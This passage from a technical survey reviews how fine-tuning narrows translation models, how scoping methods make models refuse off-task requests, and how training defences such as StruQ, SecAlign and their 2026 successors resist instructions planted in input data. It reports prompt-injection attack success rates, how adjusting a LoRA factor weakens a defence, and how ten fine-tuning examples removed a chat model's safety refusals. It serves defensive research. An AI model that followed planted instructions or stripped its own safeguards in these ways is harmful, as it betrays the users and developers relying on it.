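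If this account is right, ordinary fine-tuning might also help a model resist commands in the source text. Those commands appear inside a translation prompt, as a customer's request for formality does, so the model's tendency to ignore the request could extend to them. That would fit the WMT 2024 test suite, in which the simplest attack succeeded less often against models fine-tuned for translation than against general models. Scholz and colleagues did not test this; their general benchmarks presented each request in its own format, not as text to translate.

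They also did not run a relearning test, so the results do not show whether the ability to respond to the controls was still in the model's weights.

### Earlier evidence on data, size and LoRA

Base models can lose translation controls too. Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) had already reported this in *The Fine-Tuning Paradox* for LLaMA and Falcon models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on translations between English and German, Russian or Chinese. Since base models respond poorly to written requests, the researchers indicated the desired formality with five sample translations in the prompt.

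Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 7B produced informal German in 98.2% of the cases where the prompt called for it. After 18,000 training examples, the figure had fallen to 86.2%. Control over formality worsened with more data, even though general translation quality from German kept improving until 36,000 examples. The models also became worse at using sample translations to handle technical subjects and at using earlier sentences to resolve ambiguous words. Idioms were an exception, and the largest LLaMA model translated them as well as before or better.

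Stap and colleagues then mixed 89,000 translations with the same number of ordinary news texts in a single language. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points for formal language and 0.7 for informal, against falls of up to 19.8 and 11 after training on translations alone. Training on the mixture also gave slightly better translations on average than training on twice as many sentence pairs. The tests differed from those behind the later finding that general examples do not protect the controls, which may explain why the results appear to conflict. Base models learn from ordinary text how to follow a pattern of sample translations, so more ordinary text may help to maintain that skill. Responding to a written request such as "use formal address" may need training on such requests. The 2024 experiment also used far fewer translations.

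The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Stap's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, reports that these losses followed the same pattern at every size tested. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, studied a different question, whether a model trained on some languages could still translate others, and found that larger models were more resistant to forgetting. Their models ranged from 175 million to 8 billion parameters, and their two datasets contained 117,000 and 54 million sentence pairs. Small models with large datasets forgot the most. When they varied only the amount of data, 12,000 pairs per language did little harm and 1.2 million caused severe forgetting.

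One of their results closely resembles the loss of formality control. They trained Llama 3 8B on translations that always had English on one side, then asked it to translate between two of the other languages, such as from German into Czech. The share of its output in the requested language fell from 85% before training to 22% afterwards. Since the training data had always paired German sources with English translations, the model could ignore the name of the target language without increasing its loss. When the researchers instead wrote the training instructions in the target language, the share was 82%. So fine-tuning can make a model less likely to follow even the instruction that a translator needs most, if the training data makes that instruction redundant.

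Liu and Niehues also found that LoRA caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. In Scholz and colleagues' experiments, LoRA helped the 8-billion-parameter model retain some general ability but did not help with the controls. LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, but the matrices it adds learn from the same examples and change the model's output like any other update.

### Specialised translators and general models

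The Spanish experiment compares one model before and after training. *TOWER+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compares finished models, including translators from other groups. It also introduces IF-MT, a benchmark in which each text comes with two to four checkable instructions, such as ones about date formats or required terms. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the texts and rated from 1 to 6 how well each translation followed the instructions. The table also gives translation quality across seven widely used languages, measured with XCOMET, a relative of COMET.

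| Model | Parameters | Translation quality | IFEval | IF-MT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Specialised translators* | | | | |
| ALMA-R | 13 billion | 81.0 | 0.0 | 1.71 |
| GemmaX | 9 billion | 84.3 | 0.2 | 1.52 |
| Tower v2 | 70 billion | 86.4 | 51.2 | 3.14 |
| *General models* | | | | |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 81.9 | 66.9 | 5.07 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 82.7 | 92.2 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 86.7 | 85.2 | 5.81 |
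| *Tower+* | | | | |
| Tower+ 2B | 2 billion | 81.9 | 67.3 | 2.90 |
| Tower+ 9B | 9 billion | 86.3 | 83.8 | 4.85 |
| Tower+ 72B | 72 billion | 86.7 | 89.0 | 5.55 |

ALMA-R and GemmaX look like the best evidence so far that translation training can remove general instruction-following. However, ALMA-R's score of exactly zero suggests that its output was unusable for some other reason, since a model can satisfy some of IFEval's 541 items by accident. Rei and colleagues also prompted the specialised translators in the formats their developers recommended. Those formats may have led the models to treat every request as text to translate, so the low scores may not hold for other formats.

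The IF-MT scores of ALMA-R and GemmaX are also less informative than they appear. Neither model could translate at all when the prompt included the instructions, so the researchers removed the instructions, and the models could then comply with them only by chance. Both models also often stopped after the first or second paragraph of a longer text. They had become narrow, but also considerably less useful as translators.

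Tower v2 resembles the model that Scholz and colleagues trained on Spanish. Tower v2 was among the best translators in the comparison and retained a moderate IFEval score, but it followed translation instructions much less well than Gemma 2, which has about an eighth as many parameters. Gemma 2 and Tower+ 2B have almost the same IFEval score but very different IF-MT scores, 5.07 and 2.90. A developer can't infer from a general benchmark whether a translator will follow a customer's instructions, or infer from how it handles those instructions how it will score on the benchmark.

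The trade-off between translation and general ability is not inevitable. Rei and colleagues built Tower+ to avoid it, and only about 22% of the examples in its main fine-tuning stage were translation tasks. The largest version matched Tower v2 at translating the seven main languages and did slightly worse on a wider group of 15. Its general scores were close to those of leading models. An earlier stage of training on plain and parallel text improved translation, especially for less common languages, but reduced general ability, which later stages had to restore.

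They also found that apparent gains in instruction-following can be misleading. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised IFEval scores, but its training data imitated that benchmark and contained badly formed prompts. After they removed those prompts, the 9-billion-parameter model no longer improved.

### Translators that take more instructions

Some developers now train translation models to follow more instructions. Alibaba's *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* describes a 14-billion-parameter system for the 2026 contest, trained on all four of the contest's types of instruction, from formality to file formats. Most of the fine-tuning examples were still ordinary translations. Another Qwen model generated most of the instruction examples by adding requirements to existing sentence pairs and adapting the translations to meet them.

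After the first two stages of training, 69.5% of the system's outputs followed their instructions well enough to pass. When the developers then rewarded it for translation quality alone, the share of outputs that passed on quality rose from 74.8% to 89.4%, but the average instruction score hardly changed, from 4.08 to 4.13 out of 5. To raise the instruction score further, they used a larger general model to correct the system's own attempts at following instructions. With a final check for broken files and similar faults, 83.4% of outputs passed on instructions, the same as for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had also supplied the reward for translation quality, so the system's quality scores may be somewhat too high.

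Lumen shows that a fairly small translator can follow a wide range of translation controls if its developers train it on them directly. The developers also included general instructions in the training data to preserve broad instruction-following, and they reported no test of how the system handles requests unrelated to translation. Lumen therefore does not show that developers can teach a model these controls while removing its ability to follow other requests.

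## Training a model to refuse or ignore everything outside its task

Training a model only on translations doesn't show it how to respond to other requests. In task-locking, the developer also collects requests outside the task and trains the model on the response it should give to them. That response can be a refusal, such as saying that the model only translates. If the request is part of the text to be translated, the right response can instead be to translate it like any other sentence.

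### When a translator should refuse

If a customer types "write me a poem" in the field for translation instructions, the model can reasonably decline. But if the same words appear in the source text, the model should translate them, and refusing is as much an error as writing a poem.

Sun and Miceli-Barone asked several OpenAI models to translate a text into German that contained a question about why veins look blue and an instruction to answer it. One large model answered the question in German, falsely stating that the blood in veins is rich in oxygen. Two later models correctly translated both the instruction and the question. A refusal would have avoided the false statement, but it wouldn't have told a German reader what the source text asked.

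### Accept sets and reject sets

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways to make a model refuse requests outside its task, which they call "scoping". The developer supplies an accept set of requests within the task and a reject set of requests outside it. The goal is a model that rejects as few of the first and as many of the second as possible, while doing the task as well as before. The researchers also tested kinds of request in neither set, which is the more important test because no developer can list everything a user might ask.

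They drew most of the requests from a public collection of tasks with written instructions, including sentiment classification, summarising, dialogue and question answering. They added school mathematics problems and general requests, such as one for a recipe. Translation was not among the tasks. The two sets usually had 2,048 prompts each. The methods were:

- **System prompt:** an instruction before every request names the accepted tasks and tells the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." The other methods kept this prompt.
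- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model trains on correct answers to the accept set and on the fixed refusal for the reject set.
- **Preference learning:** each training example pairs a better response with a worse one. The correct answer is better for an accepted request, and the refusal is better for a rejected one.
- **Probe:** a small separate network reads the internal state of the unchanged model and decides whether to accept the request.
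- **Circuit breakers:** training preserves the model's internal processing of accepted requests and disrupts its processing of rejected ones.

They also tried fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers.

Circuit breakers act on representations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Let h₀(x) stand for the original model's representations of a request x at certain layers, and h(x) for those of the model in training. The two losses are

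L_accept = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

L_reject = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x)))

The first loss is the squared distance between the old and new representations, which penalises any drift on accepted requests. The second, the reject loss, uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but in a two-number example where the original is (3, 4), a new representation of (4, 3) has a reject loss of 0.96, and (4, −3) has a loss of zero. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, with weights that change during the run.

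A rejected request therefore reaches the later layers in a form they have not learned to use, and the model often repeats the same fragment over and over. Yunis and colleagues counted both this gibberish and ordinary refusals as rejections. That is reasonable for measuring whether the model answered, but a company would have to replace the gibberish with a proper message before a customer saw it.

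*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the method to stop chat models from producing harmful text. The method also made those models refuse more harmless requests, though far fewer than some other safety-trained models did.

### Requests that the training did not cover

The clearest comparison comes from two experiments with Mistral 7B Instruct. In the first, the accept set had six kinds of language task, and the reject set had mathematics problems and exercises in finding the output of a described function. The second swapped the two sets. In both, the unfamiliar requests were question answering and general requests. Each cell gives the first experiment's result, then the second's. The task score runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy with word overlap against reference answers.

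| Method | Task score | Accepted tasks wrongly refused | Reject-set tasks rejected | Unfamiliar requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 / 0.15 | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 / 0.26 | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| Preference learning | 0.21 / 0.23 | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 / 0.14 | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
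| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 / 0.27 | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |
| Probe | none | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

Fine-tuning looks almost perfect if the model is tested only on the kinds of request it was trained to reject. In the first experiment, the fine-tuned model rejected 28% of unfamiliar kinds of request, fewer than the same model with a system prompt alone. It had been trained to accept six varied tasks and reject only calculations, so it may have learned to refuse calculations and accept everything else. A model trained to reject six kinds of language task rejected 52% of the same unfamiliar kinds of request. It was also trained to accept a narrower range of tasks, so the change in what it was trained to reject may not explain the whole gain.

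Circuit breakers and probes did much better on unfamiliar requests but made more mistakes on the accepted tasks. In the first experiment, the probe wrongly refused 19% of accepted requests. Circuit breakers wrongly refused 10%, the same as the system prompt, because they preserve the original model's behaviour on accepted requests, including its mistakes. Either rate would probably be too high for a translation company.

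The methods did less harm to the task score. Fine-tuning raised it because it also taught the model the accepted tasks. Circuit breakers left it almost unchanged, and preference learning lowered it slightly in one experiment and raised it in the other.

The averages for unfamiliar requests cover only two kinds of request, and the results vary a good deal around them. For circuit breakers in the first experiment, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points.

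Yunis and colleagues also varied the number of tasks in the reject set. They kept the total at 2,048 prompts, so adding a task left fewer examples of each. Circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when there were few tasks, but as tasks were added, fine-tuning improved a great deal and circuit breakers tended to get worse. Since the total never changed, fine-tuning's improvement must have come from the variety of tasks. The number of examples mattered less, and some methods worked with as few as 128. Circuit breakers were also hard to tune, because a small change in the number of training steps could change the result a lot. The researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless the reject examples are all alike.

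For a translation model, the most important reject examples may be those closest to translation, such as requests to summarise a French text or explain its grammar. In a similar experiment, Yunis and colleagues tried to make a model accept only one kind of summarising task, such as news, and reject the others. Nearly every trained method succeeded when the reject set included other kinds of summary. When it didn't, only the probe and the methods that used circuit breakers did well.

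The usual way of detecting refusals would need to change for a translation model. The researchers looked for words such as "sorry" and "cannot" in the first 30 characters of a response. This method worked well for their tasks, but it would count a correct translation beginning "Sorry I'm late" as a refusal.

### Where training changes the model

A high rejection rate does not show that training removed anything. In the first experiment, the probe has the highest rejection rates for unfamiliar requests, yet the model behind it is unchanged. The probe only controls whether the system uses the model's abilities, so anyone who bypasses it can use all of them.

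Fine-tuning and preference learning change the weights, so they could in principle do more than add a gate. Yunis and colleagues compared each token's representation before and after training and found that both methods noticeably changed only the representations near the end of the prompt. Circuit breakers changed representations throughout the prompt, but much less for unfamiliar requests than for the kinds in the reject set.

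In models like these, a token's representation depends on that token and the ones before it, and the model begins to form its response at the end of the prompt. If the earlier representations have hardly changed, the model still processes a request for a poem much as it did before, and the training has mainly affected what it does next. That looks like a gate inside the network. It also suggests why refusals can fail, since the rest of the ability may still be intact when an input changes the decision near the end. In tests with hostile prompts, fine-tuning did poorly and circuit breakers did better, though Yunis and colleagues say no method was close to perfect.

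The representation measurements are only suggestive, because they show how much each representation moved but not what the change did, and a small change could have a large effect. The circuit breaker results do not prove removal either. A representation at right angles to the original may still contain the same information in a different form, and a short retraining might recover the ability from it. The study did not test for relearning. All of the methods that trained the model used LoRA, which left the original weights unchanged.

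The evidence therefore supports only "narrow by default", and for fine-tuning only on requests similar to those it was trained to reject.

### Treating embedded instructions as data

Refusal doesn't help when the source text contains commands, because a translator has to translate them. StruQ and SecAlign are training methods that try to make a general model carry out the developer's instruction whatever the data contains. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) rules out defences that detect an attack and then refuse to respond, and requires the model to still complete the original task.

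StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, starts with a program that places reserved markers around the instruction and the data, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. Ordinary code handles this step, so someone who controls only the data cannot insert a genuine marker.

The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues took a standard instruction-tuning dataset and left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example had data, they added an instruction from another example to that data but kept the response to the developer's instruction as the correct output. This training had little effect on general quality. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama 7B and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral 7B. The automated attack that succeeded 58% of the time on Llama succeeded 56% of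 the time on Mistral.

SecAlign addresses a weakness in StruQ's loss, −log p(y⁺ | x), where x is the input with the planted instruction and y⁺ is the desired response. This loss rewards the model for making one response more likely. But there is an astronomical number of possible responses, so training can raise the probability of y⁺ and leave the response to the planted instruction, y⁻, fairly likely. SecAlign uses preference learning to train on both. Its loss, from a method known as direct preference optimisation, is

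−log σ(β[log p(y⁺ | x) − log p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β[log p(y⁻ | x) − log p₀(y⁻ | x)])

where p₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant, here 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start the two models are identical, so both brackets are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the desired response by 5 and lowers that of the other by 15, the difference is 20. Multiplying by β gives 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13.

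In one experiment with Llama 7B, StruQ reduced the average log-probability of the unwanted responses to about −140 and SecAlign to about −300. The next table gives the success rate of the strongest attack the researchers tried on two instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

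SecAlign did not reduce either model's AlpacaEval win rate, but StruQ lowered Llama's by about 4.5 percentage points. The planted instruction always asked for one fixed word, as in the Jatmo experiments, so the injection test results have the same limits.

### Commands that belong in the output

The training examples for StruQ and SecAlign pose a problem for translation because the desired output always responds to the data as if the planted instruction were absent. That is correct for a summary of product reviews, where an instruction addressed to the model has no place, but wrong for a translation. If the source is a paragraph about a holiday followed by "Write a poem about the sea", a correct French translation includes both the paragraph and the command. The SecAlign recipe would train the model to translate only the paragraph.

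This is a consequence of the goal itself. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, a recent successor to SecAlign, define an ideal model by the equation

p_ideal(response | data with planted instruction) = p_ideal(response | data without it)

A translator that satisfied this equation would silently drop sentences from its source.

A developer could keep the rest of the method but change the desired response to a translation of the whole text, including the command. When asked for this translation, the general model might obey the command instead of translating it. But the developer knows which sentence the program added, and could have a dedicated translation network translate that sentence separately. The unwanted response would still be the poem. None of the papers describes training on pairs like this.

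Some evidence suggests that the existing recipe does less damage than its labels might lead one to expect. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version of SecAlign on 804 imperative sentences. They gave the model each sentence as data and asked it to rewrite the sentence more concisely. Much like translation, this task requires the model to preserve the command without carrying it out. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct rewrote 19.8% of the sentences correctly before the training and 78.9% after it, so the training had clearly not taught the model to ignore the content of commands altogether.

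Even so, the trained model failed on about a fifth of the sentences. Each sentence was also the only text in the data, so the test could not show whether the model tends to drop commands from longer passages. A test for translation models would need to place commands in the middle of ordinary documents and check that each command appears in the output.

A translation model also needs to follow some instructions, such as requests about formality or length. *On Instruction-Finetuning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2024) describes training a single dedicated translation network to follow several kinds of instructions, placed in a tagged section before the source text. This method adds the wanted instructions to a network that never learned to follow general ones, rather than removing instruction-following from a model that already has it.

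Legitimate instructions can still make a small general model fail at its task. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, adding instructions about the audience improved translations by models with 12 billion or more parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs that were in the wrong language or were not translations rose from 2.4–7.5% to 4.8–45.5%, depending on the language. In some of these failures, the model answered a question in the source text instead of translating it.

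### Larger models and the 2026 versions

SecAlign's good results on general quality did not extend to larger models and harder tasks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and tested the model on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks that require tools such as email and file storage. The share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

One cause was a shortcut in the training data. SecAlign had always placed the planted instruction at the end of the input data, so the model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's real request often came last, after a list of general rules, and the model sometimes returned nothing. The researchers fixed this by putting about half of the planted instructions at the start. If every planted command in a translation model's training data came at the end of a text, the model might similarly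 learn to drop the last sentence of an ordinary letter.

The other cause was that the desired responses came from an older and weaker model. Training on them pulled Llama towards that model's style as well as towards ignoring planted instructions. Meta-SecAlign instead uses the original model's own responses to the unattacked inputs. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, up from 59.8% for the original, and its largest loss on the other seven quality benchmarks was 2.7 percentage points. The researchers could not fully explain the AgentDojo increase, which didn't occur with the other models tested.

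Security also improved on SEP, a benchmark of 9,160 text tasks, each with an unrelated instruction planted in the data. The original Llama followed the planted instruction in at least one of six versions for 99.7% of the tasks. SecAlign reduced this to 12.4% and Meta-SecAlign to 4.0%.

Commercial models had high rates on the same test, 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, although both resisted nearly all of the attacks in AgentDojo. Their developers may have concentrated on attacks that misuse tools and worried less about harmless requests in a text. These models are no longer the newest, and the researchers could not see what other protections the companies used. But translation resembles SEP more than it resembles AgentDojo, so good results on agent tasks do not show that a translator built by prompting a commercial model will ignore instructions in the text it translates.

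Two successors from 2026 change the training signal. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, start from the observation that a model often does both tasks in one response. Preference learning judges a response as a whole, so it doesn't single out the words that came from the planted instruction. SecOPD has the model write a response to the attacked input and gives every token zₜ its own score:

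log p₀(zₜ | clean input, earlier tokens) − log p(zₜ | attacked input, earlier tokens)

The original model, p₀, is given the input without the planted instruction. It therefore assigns low probability to words that carry out the instruction, and those words get negative scores. Training makes them less likely and mostly leaves the rest of the response unchanged. For translation, the same scoring would penalise a correct French translation of the instruction, so SecOPD would need a different comparison input.

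The table gives Peng and colleagues' results for Qwen3.6 27B. Reward training is a comparison method in which a judge model scores each whole response. The first column shows results on SEP with fixed attacks, the second shows results with attacks that adapt to the model, and the third shows the average over seven quality benchmarks.

| Model | Fixed attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks succeeded | Average quality |
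|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Reward training | 15.0% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

SecOPD and the undefended model have equal averages, but SecOPD makes some new errors. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model had solved. Four of SecOPD's failures were mistakes in reasoning. In 20 cases it switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in ten it stopped too early. Errors like these would be serious in a translation.

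SecPO keeps SecAlign's pairs of responses but calculates p₀, the original model's probability for each response, from the clean input instead of the attacked input. Given the attacked input, the original model tends to obey the planted instruction, so SecAlign's comparison with p₀ holds the new model close to behaviour that the training is supposed to change.

SecPO gives more weight to examples where the planted instruction had a stronger effect on the original model. The margin is the quantity inside σ, and Δ measures how far the planted instruction shifted the original model's preference towards the unwanted response. SecPO's margin is SecAlign's margin minus βΔ, and a smaller margin produces a larger update. If β is 0.1, SecAlign's margin is 2 and Δ is 30, SecPO's margin is −1 and its update is about six times as large. If the planted instruction didn't change the original model's preference,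 Δ is zero and the two methods make the same update.

SecPO also trains on much stronger simulated attacks. With this defense, Qwen3.6 27B averaged 89.1% on six quality benchmarks, compared with 88.9% for the undefended model, and three kinds of adaptive attack succeeded between 1.8% and 13.3% of the time. In general, attackers who adapt to the defended model defeat the versions up to Meta-SecAlign most of the time. They still sometimes succeed against the 2026 versions, but much less often.

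Small differences between these papers' results deserve little weight. The success rate of fixed attacks against Meta-SecAlign on SEP with Qwen3.6 27B is 6.4% in the Meta-SecAlign paper, 2.9% in *SecPO* and 28.9% in *SecOPD*. The three teams overlap, but the papers differ in how they trained the model and judged success. Both 2026 papers report a much larger gap between Meta-SecAlign and its successors under adaptive attack.

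These methods restrict instruction-following to one channel and don't try to remove it. Their developers count it as a success when the model follows instructions in that channel as well as before. If a translation company used one of these methods, anyone who could type in the instruction field could still get the model to write a poem, unless the company also trained it to refuse such requests.

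Meta-SecAlign makes it unusually easy to see that the original behaviour survives fine-tuning. It trains Llama with LoRA and multiplies the added matrices by an adjustable factor. Whoever runs the model can lower that factor without retraining, which makes attacks succeed more often, and setting it to zero restores the original Llama.

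## Unlearning, and whether a lost ability is erased or hidden

Meta-SecAlign leaves Llama's original weights in place. Full fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which makes it much harder to tell whether a missing ability is erased or only hidden. The evidence comes from abilities that models lost by accident while learning something else and from deliberate attempts at unlearning.

### A shift in the inferred task

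A model's response depends on which task it infers from the prompt and on how well it can do that task. In simplified form, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, write this as

p(response | prompt) = Σ p(response | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. Suppose someone types "How did US states get their names?" and a chat model gives a probability of 0.95 to answering and 0.05 to translating. If it answers well 80% of the time when it tries, the chance of a good answer is 0.76. Training on translations might reduce 0.95 to 0.02 and leave the 80% alone. The chance of a good answer would then be 0.016, and a tester might conclude that the model no longer knew any geography.

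Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an explanation of this kind, the task inference hypothesis, in 2024. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that a different prompt can restore a lost capability. When that happens, the weights must still contain the capability, because changing a prompt doesn't change the weights.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea by changing a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They found the ten attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that most affected whether a model did a task correctly. They added up the average outputs of those heads to get a "function vector", a list of numbers that represents the task. They then fine-tuned chat models on a series of other tasks, which lowered their scores on Hellaswag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage.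 Adding the original Hellaswag vector while the model ran raised its score by 7.3 points on average in one series. Subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised another score from 39.5 to 49.1. Neither change altered the weights, so at least some of the lost skill was still there. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried five layers and reported the best result.

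Prompting does not always bring back a hidden ability. After Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on a series of classification tasks, its Hellaswag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five. Using worked examples to try to recover the skill would have made the loss look worse.

*Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, comes closer to instruction-following. It tested each piece of knowledge in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it had to pick the number or letter of the right answer from a list. After fine-tuning on six tasks in turn, accuracy on general tests fell by 10.2 points in the instruction form and rose by 1.9 in the knowledge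 form. Scholz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their Spanish translator, whose IFEval score fell much further than its ability to write Python. However, choosing from a list is only a small part of instruction-following.

The 2024 study also extracted a vector for each instruction. On common-sense questions, adding the vector raised accuracy from 24% to 68% in one setting, and removing it lowered accuracy from 52% to zero in another. This suggests that a model can stop following an instruction after a fairly small internal change. But each vector belonged to one instruction, so the result does not show that a single mechanism controls instruction-following in general.

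### A wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models small enough for their internal workings to be examined. They trained a transformer to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. On those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one.

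The researchers call such an added step a "wrapper". In a model fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the original ability to count a's, and performance on the new task fell. A simple classifier could also read the number of a's from the model's internal activity. Higher learning rates changed the original skill more, particularly when the data did not offer the shortcut. A wrapper is one possible outcome of fine-tuning, and this experiment's setup favored it.

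A translator's wrapper might be a small change that sends every input to the translation skill. The researchers' second experiment is closer to that case because its models followed written instructions to produce simple children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a twist, using three methods all involving filtering twists out of the data. They then retrained each model to write twists, and gave the same training to a model that had never trained on stories with twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist at the higher of two learning rates.

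| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering with randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering with mix and match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering with randomisation gives the fairest comparison, because that model started at the same 12% as the one that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps it reached 56%, while the other reached 31%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, and the difference would then be nine stories against five. The training loss is stronger evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

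### Facts that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

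To find out what remained, the researchers retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The people were invented, so learning one person's birthday could not help with another's. When the model had trained on the new people for only 150 steps, retraining recovered nearly 100% of the answers in the other half. At the end of training on the new people, it recovered 96%. The model therefore still stored almost all of the answers it had seemed to forget, but could no longer access them without retraining.

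The same study includes a more extreme example involving safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat initially resisted all the harmful requests in a test. After training on ten examples that changed how it described itself, it resisted none. Training on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as the recovery of the original safety training. That is plausible, but ten refusals might also teach a capable model to refuse such requests for the first time. Giving the same ten examples to a model without safety training would have helped distinguish these explanations.

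Palit and colleagues found that real loss can occur alongside the hidden kind. They also used invented biographies, but drew the new people's answers from a different set than some of the old people's answers. Recall of those old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then declined slowly and permanently.

Their explanation uses logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The change in an old fact's logits has two parts:

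change in logits = common shift + change specific to that fact

Suppose the correct answer to a question about someone's hometown is Boston, which has a logit of 6, while Leeds has 4 and the new answer, Paris, has 3. If training on new facts adds 5 to Paris for every question, Paris now has the highest logit, 8. But Boston is still ahead of Leeds, and subtracting the common shift restores the right answer. When the researchers subtracted the shift in their small transformer, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline caused by the changes specific to each fact.

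They got a similar result with a real language model, OLMo 2 1B. They fine-tuned it on new facts and then removed the strongest direction from each matrix of weight changes. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts also recovered during training. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered during training, but the edit still restored most of it. The researchers suggest that this is because the kind of product hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift kept helping the model and training did not reverse it.

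Translation data may be an extreme case of this. Every example rewards translating the input, so a general shift towards translation would help throughout training. By analogy, the model's tendency to answer requests could stay hidden as long as training continued. The slower, lasting loss would also accumulate, and a million sentence pairs might cause a good deal of it. Nobody seems to have distinguished the two effects in a translation model.

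### A pull towards pretrained behaviour

Later training may also undo fine-tuning because fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The stiffer spring, which corresponds to the larger dataset, stretches less. In their theory, a small amount of further training changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data should worsen about 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation treats the model as having trained on all the data together and assumes a particular statistical distribution, so the ratio should not be taken literally.

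Their experiments are more modest. They fine-tuned base models, saved three successive versions, and trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.167 going from the third version to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier versions' outputs may also have been easier for any model to predict, which would produce the same pattern without a pull towards pretraining.

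In another experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews produced negative output sooner and ended up more negative. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a rebound towards pretrained behaviour. But training on negative reviews lowers the sentiment score directly, so the score alone does not show that a model has returned to its state before fine-tuning.

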